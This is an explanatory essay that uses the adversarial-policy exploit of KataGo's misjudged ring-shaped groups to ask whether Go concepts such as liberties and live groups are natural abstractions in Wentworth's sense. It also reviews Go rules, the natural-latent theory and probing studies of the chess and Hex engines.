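# Do the exploitable weaknesses of superhuman game engines reveal natural abstractions or engine errors?

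## The question, and the Go needed to follow it

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Each tries to control more of the board than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, and later programs are stronger still. The best known of these is KataGo, which anyone can download. Players everywhere practise against it and use it to analyse their own games.

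KataGo can nevertheless lose large groups of stones that a club player would save. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) showed that an opponent can surround and capture such a group if its stones form a closed ring. KataGo typically rates its winning chances above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured. One member of the research team, a strong amateur, learned the method from game records and won with it even after giving a KataGo bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given nine stones would expect to beat any opponent, human or machine.

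Does this failure show that the simplest concepts of Go are habits of human players, which a very capable learner need not pick up? Or did the engine learn those concepts nearly right, with a fault caused by its design and training? The first answer would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that many different learners arrive at much the same summaries of a system, and that these summaries largely include human concepts. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) leaned toward the first answer, and a dispute followed. It centres on two concepts, the liberty and the live group.

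### Stones, chains and liberties

A stone never moves once a player has placed it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a chain; diagonal contact does not count. (English-language writers disagree on the term. Landman (1996), in *Eyespace Values in Go*, prefers "unit" and lists chain, string, group, block and army as alternatives.) A liberty is an empty point next to a chain along a line. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board.

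A row of three black stones in the middle of an empty board has eight empty points next to it: three above, three below, and one at each end. These are the chain's liberties, and White would need eight moves to fill them and capture it. A row of *n* stones in the open has 2*n* + 2 liberties. Along the edge of the board, the same row has only *n* + 2, because there are no points on one side.

Now bend the row of three into an L. It has seven liberties, one fewer, because the empty point in the crook of the L touches two of the stones and still counts once. This small complication matters later. A liberty count has an exact definition, the size of a set:

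$$\text{liberties}(C) = |\{\,p : p \text{ is empty and next to some stone of } C\,\}|$$

Adding up the empty neighbours of each stone in the L would give eight. For a closed ring of eight stones around one empty point, the same shortcut gives sixteen. The true number is thirteen, made up of twelve points outside the ring and the one in the middle, which the shortcut counts four times because four of the stones touch it.

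A chain with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. A player may not fill the last liberty of their own chain unless the move captures enemy stones, because removing those stones opens a liberty. Some rule sets allow the move even without a capture. No move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which stops the players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. The game ends when both players pass. Each side then scores one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White gets extra points, usually 7.5, for moving second.

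### Eyes, and groups that live

The attacker can keep filling liberties, so a surrounded chain needs some that the attacker cannot fill. These come from eyes, which are empty points that the chain encloses. If a black chain has only one eye, White can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye. That move is legal because it takes Black's last liberty and captures the chain. White cannot do this to a chain with two eyes, because a white stone in one eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye stayed open, and White cannot fill both at once.

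The two shapes below, with X for a black stone and a dot for an empty point, both live, for different reasons.

```
X X X X X        X X X X X X
X . X . X        X . . . . X
X X X X X        X X X X X X
```

The left one has two eyes, so it would survive even if Black passed for the rest of the game. The right one has a single space of four points. If White plays on one of the two middle points, Black takes the other and ends up with an eye on each side. But Black has to answer. If Black passed every time, White could fill the outside, then the inside, and capture the whole chain.

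A group can also consist of several chains that share their eyes. Landman's sufficient condition is that such a group is alive if its chains completely surround at least two single-point eyes and every chain touches at least two of them. If a chain touches only one, the attacker may be able to capture that chain and so destroy the eye, which players call a false eye. Players normally recognise false eyes by a local rule of thumb based on the eye's diagonal neighbours. For a Black eye to be real, Black must control three of these points in the middle of the board, two on the edge, or one in the corner.

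That rule can fail when the group forms a loop that contains the eye. Chains that look separate near the eye can meet the condition through the far side of the loop, and then an eye that is false by the local test is real. A group can even live with two "false" eyes. Landman calls such positions extremely rare and cites one from a 1988 professional game. So the human shorthand also goes wrong on loops, though a player who notices the loop can apply the definition and get the right answer.

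In 1976, David Benson's *Life in the Game of Go* gave an exact condition for the strictest notion of life, in which chains survive even if their owner passes every turn. Black's stones divide the rest of the board into regions, which are connected areas that contain no black stones but may contain white ones. A region is *vital* to a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. A set of black chains lives unconditionally if each chain has at least two vital regions and every chain bordering those regions is also in the set. To find the set, a program starts with all the black chains and discards any that have fewer than two vital regions. It then discards every region that borders a discarded chain, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

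To prove that such chains are safe, suppose White is about to capture the first of them. The capturing stone goes into only one region, so at least one of the chain's two vital regions must already be full of white stones. But the last white stone played there had no liberties and captured nothing, since White had not yet captured any of the chains, and the rules forbid such a move.

Players use "live" much more broadly, for any group that the opponent cannot capture if its owner answers correctly, such as the row of four above. Niu and Müller measured the difference in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*. On the final positions of 31 amateur games, Benson's test proved only 16.9 per cent of the points on the board safe. Their own solver, which searches through the defender's possible replies to each attacking move, proved 51.3 per cent safe. The players had stopped because they saw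 nothing left to fight over, so much of what they took as settled depended on replies that nobody had to play.

The wider notion is also less precise, because it depends on reading ahead. Landman points out a gap even in its definition, since two groups can each be alive when considered alone, while one enemy move threatens both and only one can be saved. A few groups live without two eyes, in a standoff called *seki*, where whichever side moves first loses its stones. "Liberty" and "live group" are thus different kinds of concept. A few lines of code can count liberties exactly, but whether a group is alive depends on the best play of both sides, which neither a human nor a program can usually check in full on a crowded board.

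A dead group is one that its owner cannot save even by moving first. Human players rarely bother to capture it. When the game ends, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo trains under rules that score the board automatically, with no such agreement.

### Capturing races and rings

Sometimes two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. One has to capture the other, so the players take turns filling each other's liberties. According to the reference article *Go (game)*, the group with more liberties or the better shape generally wins such a capturing race.

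In the simplest case, with no eyes and no shared liberties, counting liberties shows who wins the race. Suppose Black has four liberties and White has three, and White moves first. White's moves reduce Black to three, two and then one, while Black's replies reduce White to two, one and then none, so Black captures the group. If Black had started with three, White would have won by moving first. The count also affects where to play, because a player who is ahead by two can leave the fight for one move to gain something elsewhere, but loses the group if that lead was a miscount.

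A cyclic group is one whose stones form a large closed ring around other stones. Suppose Black has enclosed a small white group, and White has then enclosed the black ring from outside. Black cannot capture the inner white group if it has two eyes. Unless Black can make two eyes, break out or capture some of the surrounding stones, White can capture the ring by filling all its liberties, inside and outside. To a human this is an ordinary life-and-death problem, even though the group is ring-shaped.

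### How a self-play engine chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Engines of this design have two parts, a neural network and a tree search.

The network takes in a position and returns two main outputs. The policy is a probability for every move, high for moves that look good. The value is an estimate of who will win. The network is convolutional, which means it keeps a list of numbers for each point on the board, and each layer updates those numbers using the previous ones at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves only a short distance across the board in each layer.

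The search then reads ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule. At each position already in the tree, the search goes down to the move *c* with the highest score

$$\text{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where *V* is the average value of everything found so far below that move, *P* is the probability from the policy, and *N* counts how often the search has gone that way. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as the visits mount up. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, runs the network on it, and feeds the new value into the averages above. The engine finally chooses its move according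 to the visit counts. The usual measure of how hard it has searched is visits, the number of positions it examines before each move.

The policy strongly influences which moves the search examines. Suppose it assigns one move a probability of 90 per cent and another 1 per cent. An untried move starts with the value of the position it is played from, less a small penalty. With the constants in Wu's paper, and with values otherwise equal, the unlikely move gets its first visit after the likely one has had roughly 460. If the unlikely move is the only one that saves a group, a quick search may never examine it. Even when the search does, it still relies on the network's value output for each new position. Reading ahead corrects the network's errors when it leads to positions that the network evaluates well. If the network misjudges all of those positions in the same way, more visits won't correct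 the error until the search is deep enough to reach the capture itself.

Training needs no human games. The network starts with random weights, and the engine plays against itself. The policy learns from those games to predict how the search distributed its visits, and the value learns to predict who won. Each small improvement in the network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. The engine learns little beyond the positions that its own play produces.

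### KataGo, and what its network receives ready-made

Wu's main aim was to reduce the computation this process needs. His main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, produced 4.2 million games, and overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Several of his changes are not specific to Go. For instance, KataGo searches only briefly on three turns out of four, so it finishes more games and provides more results for training the value. Two or three of the network's blocks of layers also pool information from the whole board by taking the average and maximum of some of the network's numbers, so distant points can affect each other without information passing step by step across the board.

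Wu also varied the games KataGo trained on. Games start with some randomly chosen moves, some are handicap games, many are on smaller boards, and a small share branch off into moves the engine would not normally play. Wu wanted the training to include positions in which both sides had played badly, because KataGo was meant to help amateurs with their own games. KataGo therefore trained on more than polished play, though none of these measures specifically targets large rings.

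Another change comes close to teaching life and death directly. An AlphaZero-style value prediction learns only from whether each game was won or lost, which doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. KataGo's network must also predict who will own each point at the end. If it predicts that a black group will live and White captures it, the error appears on exactly those points. The ownership prediction does not choose moves, but when Wu removed both the ownership and score targets, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

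Of KataGo's changes to AlphaZero's design, the change to the input matters most to the question of natural abstractions. AlphaZero uses no hand-coded knowledge of tactics. KataGo's network, as Wu described it, receives eighteen yes-or-no maps of the board, several of which ordinary code computes in advance.

| Maps | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points that are on the board |
| 2 | Own stones; opponent's stones |
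| 3 | Stones with exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | Moves that the repetition rule forbids |
| 5 | The last five moves |
| 3 | Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago |
| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | Areas safe by a version of Benson's condition, for each side |

A ladder is a chase in which one side repeatedly puts a chain in atari, and each attempt to escape leaves the chain with too few liberties to get away. It can run from corner to corner of the board, and a single stone in its path can change the outcome. Ladders are therefore hard for a network that passes information along in short steps.

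All this help has a moderate effect. Wu ran a shorter training of about two days without the Go-specific inputs (and without two small shortcuts for ending games). The network was about 160 points weaker on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess also uses, and needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach a given strength. Because he removed everything together, his figures cannot isolate what the liberty maps contribute, but they do show that a network can become strong without them.

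When KataGo correctly handles a chain with two liberties, that is poor evidence that it learned the concept, because the count was in its input. But the input maps stop at three liberties, so the network has to work out any larger count from the stones, if it represents the count at all. The same goes for life in the players' sense, because the last row of the table covers only the narrow kind that holds even if the owner never answers a move. A big ring in the middle of a fight usually has more than three liberties and no Benson-safe area, so the input usually doesn't tell KataGo how many liberties the ring has or whether it is alive.

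KataGo is very good at that kind of judgement by ordinary measures. Wang and colleagues attacked a later network, which had taken at least 15,881 processor-days to train. They estimated its rating without search at about 2,740 on a public rating list of professionals, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, they estimated its rating at about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. These estimates chain together results between different programs, on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Their own attack is an exception, because the program they trained to beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. "Superhuman" here describes results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. Those results don't show how well the engine plays in positions that such opponents almost never bring about.

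## What would make a concept a natural abstraction

John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he explained why the hypothesis would matter if true. People care about things like trees, cars and other people, which a particle-by-particle description of the world doesn't mention. If AI systems form roughly the same concepts as people, people can hope to find those concepts inside a system and use them to specify what they want.

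An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary that discards most of the detail. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle. His hypothesis combines three claims about such summaries. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information that matters far away fits in a summary with far fewer variables than the system. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language.

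Any of these could fail even if the others held. The world might be easy to summarize, but learners with different needs might each keep a different summary. Learners might converge on a concept no human has thought of. Or people might share concepts only because they have similar brains, in which case their agreement would not be evidence about other kinds of learner.

Wentworth therefore proposed a separate experiment for each claim. The test of abstractability is to simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that matters at a distance fits into a few variables. The test of human-compatibility is to check whether people recognise those variables. The test of convergence is to train a learner in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learner. A Go engine that has taught itself the game comes close to this last experiment,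 except that nobody has first calculated what the abstractions of Go are. People who cite liberties as a test case are assuming that a familiar and simple concept must be a natural one.

### Information that travels, and information stored everywhere

Wentworth's first mathematical account of abstraction starts from distance. Picture a line of people passing on a message, each of whom hears only the person before. The tenth person cannot know more about the original message than the ninth did. The same holds for any chain of variables $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \dots$ in which each one influences only the next:

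$$I(X_1; X_{n+1}) \le I(X_1; X_n)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. It cannot rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. From then on, the remaining information passes from link to link almost without loss. This is the idea behind Wentworth's telephone theorem, which Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) stated and proved formally in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his programme. In the limit, only information that the chain conserves perfectly survives.

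A gas shows why this should leave so little. According to Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan*, every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. Soon no observer, however clever, can predict anything about the motion except what follows from conserved quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules.

Wentworth's later account replaces distance with redundancy. Information is redundant if many separate parts of a system each reveal it. The speed of a turning gear is redundant because any small patch of the gear is enough to work it out, whereas the exact velocity of one atom can be found only from that atom. His test for redundancy is to redraw one variable at random so that it fits with all the others, then do the same to another, and continue for a long time. Anything the final state still reveals about the original must have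 been stored in more than one place. He argues that all information relevant at a distance is redundant in this sense, although Chan and colleagues regard his argument as a sketch that still needs a proof.

### Natural latents

The most precise version of the idea so far comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be parts of a system and Λ a latent. Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

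$$\textbf{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\textbf{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_i(X_i)\ \text{ for every } i$$

Mediation means that the parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that each part on its own is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium roughly satisfies both conditions. It can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant chunk.

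Both conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε, measured in bits:

$$D_{KL}\Big(P(X,\Lambda)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\Big) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

The left-hand quantity measures how far the parts are from being independent given Λ. The right-hand quantity is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing a single part.

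Their central theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ satisfies mediation and another quantity Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. Once Λ is fixed, the first and second parts are independent, yet Λ′ can still be computed from either one, and the two results always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither of them varies, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. They contain the same information even if two very different minds came up with them. In the approximate case the errors add, and Λ leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

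Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it a thousand times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another thousand flips. The two results nearly always agree. On average, one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other, so redundancy nearly holds. Given the coin's bias, the two batches are independent, so by the theorem the bias must determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits. The majority side is not itself a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Carol cannot tell from a heads majority whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 per cent of the time, and the two batches share that bias as well.

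The theorem matters to the hypothesis because it shows when one agent can be sure of expressing its concept in another agent's terms. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if Alice's is natural. Hers must satisfy redundancy because Bob's latent might be a complete record of one part, and she would have to recover her latent from that record alone.

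The theorem doesn't show what either agent will learn, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition about that. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts share, which should suit a learner that can pass along little information. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input. The theorem assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions, so it doesn't apply to two Go players who disagree about whether a ring will die.

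### Liberties and life under the definition

Before anyone can apply the definition to Go, they have to choose the parts, and a great deal depends on the choice.

The obvious parts are regions of the board, such as the areas inside and outside a black ring. Suppose the ring has one or two liberties inside and seven or eight outside, with all four combinations equally likely, so the total is eight, nine or ten. Redundancy fails because someone who sees only the inside still has one bit of uncertainty about the total. Mediation also fails, because the inside and outside counts are independent until the total is known. If the total is nine, for example, one liberty inside means there must be eight outside. On average, knowing the total creates half a bit of dependence between the two counts.

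Chan and colleagues mention the term "synergistic" for information that parts hold only in combination. The liberty count of a large chain is synergistic over regions of the board. So is whether a group is alive, because a single eye doesn't show that it is, and the second may be at the far end of the group.

The conclusion reverses if the parts are the eventual fates of the stones. The opponent captures a chain all at once, so one stone's fate determines the fate of every other stone in the chain. Once the chain's fate is known, its stones carry no further information about one another's fates. The same is roughly true of a group, though an attacker sometimes cuts off and captures one chain while the rest escapes. A group's status is therefore about as good a natural latent over the fates of its stones as Go has. Training KataGo to predict ownership pushes it towards this summary. But a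 player needs to know a group's status before its fate is visible, and has to work it out from information scattered across the position.

Go's determinism causes a different problem. If one part is the position and the other is whether a certain group survives under best play, survival meets both conditions exactly, because the position determines it and, once it is known, nothing about the second part can vary. Any other fact that the position determines would also pass if it were made the second part, even whether the number of stones on the board is odd. Passing the test therefore means little unless there is an independent reason to divide the system that way.

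Chan and colleagues raise the general objection that whether information is redundant depends on how a system is described. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some midpoint. The particles' positions share information, but if the system is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, it contains no redundant information. In Go, KataGo's input maps mark liberty counts only up to three. Any one stone of a chain reveals the count within that range, which makes it redundant, but no single stone reveals a higher count. Whether liberty count passes the redundancy test therefore depends on how the programmer chose to describe the board.

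In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth argued that physics suggests how to divide up a system, because things directly affect only what is near them in space and time. Go has a similar locality, because the capture rule refers only to neighbouring points. But under that division the liberty count of a large chain is synergistic, so locality doesn't make it a natural abstraction.

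Go also has nothing equivalent to chaos. A stone never moves, so the position at move 150 still shows most of what was there at move 100. Some details stop mattering, but they remain on the board. In a simple capturing race, only the number of empty points next to a chain matters, not which points they are, so the liberty count summarizes the chain as the angle summarizes a gear. The race even has a conserved quantity. Each attacking move removes one liberty, so as long as nobody finds a way to gain any, the liberties left plus the attacking moves already played stay constant. This seems to me the best argument for calling the count natural, though it is based on what happens in races and very little on the formal definition.

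Go's rules are artificial, so Wentworth's hypothesis may not cover its concepts. In the interview, he separates mathematical abstractions, such as information, from physical ones, such as a water bottle, and his hypothesis is about the physical world. Chan and colleagues note that the current theory does not directly cover the mathematical kind. One could reply that for a self-play engine the rules are the physical world. Even then, the rules make some liberty counts much more important than others. A learner has to tell zero liberties from one to know when a capture happens, and one from two to see it coming. Nothing in the rules refers to eleven liberties, and a learner has a reason to tell eleven from twelve only if long capturing races come up.

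### Attractors and near copies

Chan and colleagues make explicit a claim that Wentworth's original three claims leave implicit, which is that the abstractions learners actually use form a roughly discrete set. Their example is a gear, which has a speed and a temperature. In principle a learner could track three parts speed plus two parts temperature, or any other mixture in a continuous range, but the set contains speed and none of these mixtures. They expect a little blurring, since different goals and surroundings may favour slightly different versions of a concept, but not so much that one concept shades into the next.

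On this reading, a natural concept acts as an attractor. A learner that begins with a near copy of it and keeps improving ends up with the concept itself, because near copies are harder to learn, take more computation to use or predict less well. Wentworth defended a view of this kind in the discussion under the essay *Abstractions are not Natural*. A learner can reach correct answers from raw detail with an enormous amount of computation, or it can save computation by using an abstraction that doesn't fit the world and make mistakes as a result. To reason correctly with little computation, he argues, it has to use the natural abstractions.

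A program can perform well without using natural concepts. It could scramble its input, work on the scrambled version, unscramble the answer at the end, and perform perfectly with nothing recognisable in between. Wentworth gave this example on AXRP and said that he expects two other things to push networks towards natural concepts. Training may favour solutions that still work when the network's parameters change slightly, and it may favour strategies that still work when the data changes slightly. If he is right, an engine's strength is weak evidence that its concepts are natural, and its robustness is better evidence.

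On a less demanding reading, two learners have the same concept if their versions agree in nearly all ordinary cases. The theorem about natural latents supports only this reading, because its error term is an average, which can be small despite near-total failure in a narrow class of cases. In the coin example, most of the 0.058 bits come from coins within about 0.03 of perfectly fair. These are roughly 6 per cent of the total, and the uncertainty about which side will win is close to a full bit for them, while for most other coins there is almost no doubt.

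The same arithmetic applies to "live group". Two versions of the concept could contradict each other in one position in ten thousand and agree in all the others. Knowing one version would then leave at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other, a fortieth of the error in the coin example. By the approximate definition, they are practically the same concept. But if every exception is a large ring, an opponent who knows this can try to build one in every game.

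The attractor reading rules out such a stopping place, at least for learners that are capable enough. This is a strong claim, because training doesn't penalise an error that never shows up in it. Training would have to remove the error indirectly, because the true concept is simpler or easier to represent than the flawed one, and it is hard to know in advance that it will be. For example, adding up the empty neighbours of each stone gives nearly the same result as the liberty count and isn't obviously harder to learn. Chan and colleagues observe that no theorem in the programme shows natural abstractions to be discrete, so the attractor reading is still a conjecture.

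### Natural, human, exact, useful

Four properties of a concept are easy to confuse in this dispute: being natural, in the sense that many kinds of learner would arrive at it; being one that people happen to use; having an exact definition; and helping to win games.

The metre is a human concept but not a natural one. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that other cultures measured in cubits or stadia, and that what these units share is the concept of distance. People have also lacked some natural concepts. Nobody can see infrared or radio waves, but Wentworth notes that both became useful abstractions once human capabilities had grown enough. Chan and colleagues are clear that human-compatibility does not require people to already use every natural abstraction.

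An exact definition is easy to give, even for a concept that no player has any use for, such as whether the number of stones on the board is odd. Benson's unconditional life is exact and useful, but it covers too little of a real game for players to rely on it. The usual human test for a false eye helps to win games, but it is not exact, because it fails on some loops. A player who has noticed that one particular program always mishandles a certain opening knows something very useful for beating it, but no other learner would have any reason to know it.

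A concept isn't natural just because it is exact, useful or used by humans. Liberties have all three properties, which is probably why they seem an obvious candidate. An engine that wins without counting the liberties of big chains shows that the exact count is rarely useful against its usual opponents, but this doesn't settle whether liberties are a natural concept.

### Objections, and what would count as evidence

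One gap in the theory, Chan and colleagues point out, is that information theory ignores how a system stores information. Some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Applying one to a message gives a result that contains all of the original information but doesn't help anyone read the message. If two learners' concepts were related in this way, they would count as mathematically equivalent, even though neither learner could understand the other. The objection has some force in Go, where the bare board already contains all the information about how many liberties a ring has, so what matters is whether the engine extracts it.

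They also object that the telephone theorem holds only at infinite distance, whereas useful concepts work at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but is lost in the noise by the next galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell have since improved the theory with results that hold for finite systems with a stated error. But Wentworth and Lorell still assume that the agents agree on how to divide the world into parts, and their paper contains no theorem that learners under some kind of pressure will end up with natural latents. In 2023, Chan and colleagues named the lack of such a theorem as one of the main gaps.

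The experimental evidence is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence for natural abstractions that people learn new words from a handful of examples, that researchers find human concepts in neural networks, and that researchers can often merge separately trained networks. Chan and colleagues cite similar evidence, but also an experiment in which networks of the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of one mathematical task. Many of the networks also learned from human photographs or writing, which could explain their human concepts even if those concepts aren't natural abstractions. Engines trained purely by self-play avoid this problem, although a programmer gave KataGo some human concepts through its input.

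*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis itself. Its main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, where an agent moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One agent scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another sees the same grid under the same limits, but scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The essay predicts that if both have to keep their programs short, the first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". An agent with unlimited memory might form no concepts and instead store a rule for each of the 36 squares. The essay makes similar points about agents with different senses or surroundings. A defender can answer each case by requiring the learners to have similar senses, surroundings, limits and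 goals, but with enough conditions the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

In his reply, Wentworth accepted only one of these conditions, that the learners must live in mostly the same environment. Their senses can differ, although the more they differ, the more capable the learners must be before they converge. Their goals and limits can differ too, and he said that a failure to converge across different goals and pressures would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. Another commenter added that if both agents played on the same grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

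However, his reply also requires that the learners' goals and pressures reward fairly general abilities, and that the learners actually acquire them. A narrower or weaker agent may use only some of the natural abstractions. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a learner that lacks some concept was not general enough. This defence is easy to make for Go engines, which are better than any human at one game and can do nothing else.

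This defence has a limit, because Wentworth says the hypothesis predicts that even weak and narrow agents will choose from a fixed, discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuous range. An engine that lacks a concept altogether is therefore not much of a problem for his view. It would be a bigger problem if capable learners settled on a near copy of a concept and stayed there, especially if different learners settled on different near copies. Go is a fairly good place to look for this, because it removes most of the differences that the grid example depends on. Every player sees the whole board, follows essentially the same rules and plays to win. The main remaining differences are in how the players process a position and which positions they have seen before.

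## Which human concepts have been found inside game engines

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, an engine that has only played against itself should learn many of the concepts that people use for the same game. Researchers have found a good number of these concepts inside networks for chess, Hex and Go, including some that are not easy to compute from the board. Most of this evidence comes from a tool called a linear probe, so its strength depends on what a probe can detect.

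### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate formula for predicting a fact about the position from those numbers alone.

Suppose the fact is whether any black chain is in atari. A researcher first has an ordinary program label a large set of positions yes or no. The researcher then runs each position through the trained network, without changing the network, and records the activations *z* at one layer. The next step is to find the weights *w* and the constant *b* for which

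$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

comes closest to the labels. The formula multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. (For a quantity such as a liberty count, researchers drop σ and use the total itself.) The last step is to score the formula on positions that played no part in the fitting. Repeating the procedure at every layer, and on copies of the network saved during training, shows where and when the information appears.

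The probe's formula has to be simple. The stones on the board determine whether a chain is in atari, so a powerful enough probe could compute the answer from any complete record of them, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. A layer can't add information about the position, but it can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum is enough to extract it.

Even a simple probe can give misleading results. The concept may already be easy to read off the board, or the probe may have so many activations to choose from that some combination fits by luck. To check for the first problem, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted the same kind of probe directly to the network's input. If that probe does equally well, the network has not made the concept any easier to read. To check for the second, they fitted probes to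 random numbers unrelated to the positions, since a probe that can predict those could fit anything.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers gave its scoring formula separate terms for human concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 specific features of their own, such as forks and pins. A typical probe used 100,000 positions from human games for fitting and another 30,000 for the final score.

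For numerical concepts the measure is *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's total score, which sums up which side stands better and by how much, exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block on. Early in training this probe was close to useless. Its *r*² began to climb after about 16,000 of the million training steps, passed 0.75 after 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started to appear at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave similar results, so at least two networks of the same design converge.

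Some of the concepts require looking ahead. One probe detects whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rises from layer to layer. The probes read only the network, with no search running, so the layers must be working out some of the consequences of possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports a similar result for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a different type of network. Its network represents good moves further in the future, and in some positions its output depends heavily on these representations.

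In a well-trained network, probes for other concepts, such as threats and material balance, are most accurate in an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results, then discards them or stores them in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network had never computed them.

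Probes for a few concepts, most of them involving pawns, scored close to zero at every layer. One of these concepts was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. These failures do not prove that the network lacks the concepts, because the fitting procedure penalises large weights and so favours probes that use few activations. Suppose the network marks a queen that the opponent can capture, whichever square she is on. A probe fitted under this penalty may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss threatened queens elsewhere, even though the network marks those correctly too.

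### Hex, and whether an engine plays by what it encodes

A network can encode a concept without using it, so Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style Hex engine for both encoding and use. In Hex, two players take turns placing permanent stones on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The engine played on a 9×9 board. When it moved first, it won 92 per cent of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

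The nine concepts came from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other, much as Black replies in the four-point eye space described earlier. Two of the nine are about where not to move. A *dead* cell, for example, cannot affect the result no matter who fills it.

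To test whether the network encoded each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept. Some boards had the pattern at varying places among random enemy stones, and others had the pattern's stones scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board by one fixed shuffle. This kept the information but separated cells that used to touch, so the pattern no longer meant anything in Hex. They subtracted the probes' accuracy on shuffled boards from their accuracy on unshuffled ones. The difference was large for most of the useful patterns, but smaller for the negative concepts and for two patterns near the edge that the probes could detect without relying much on the network.

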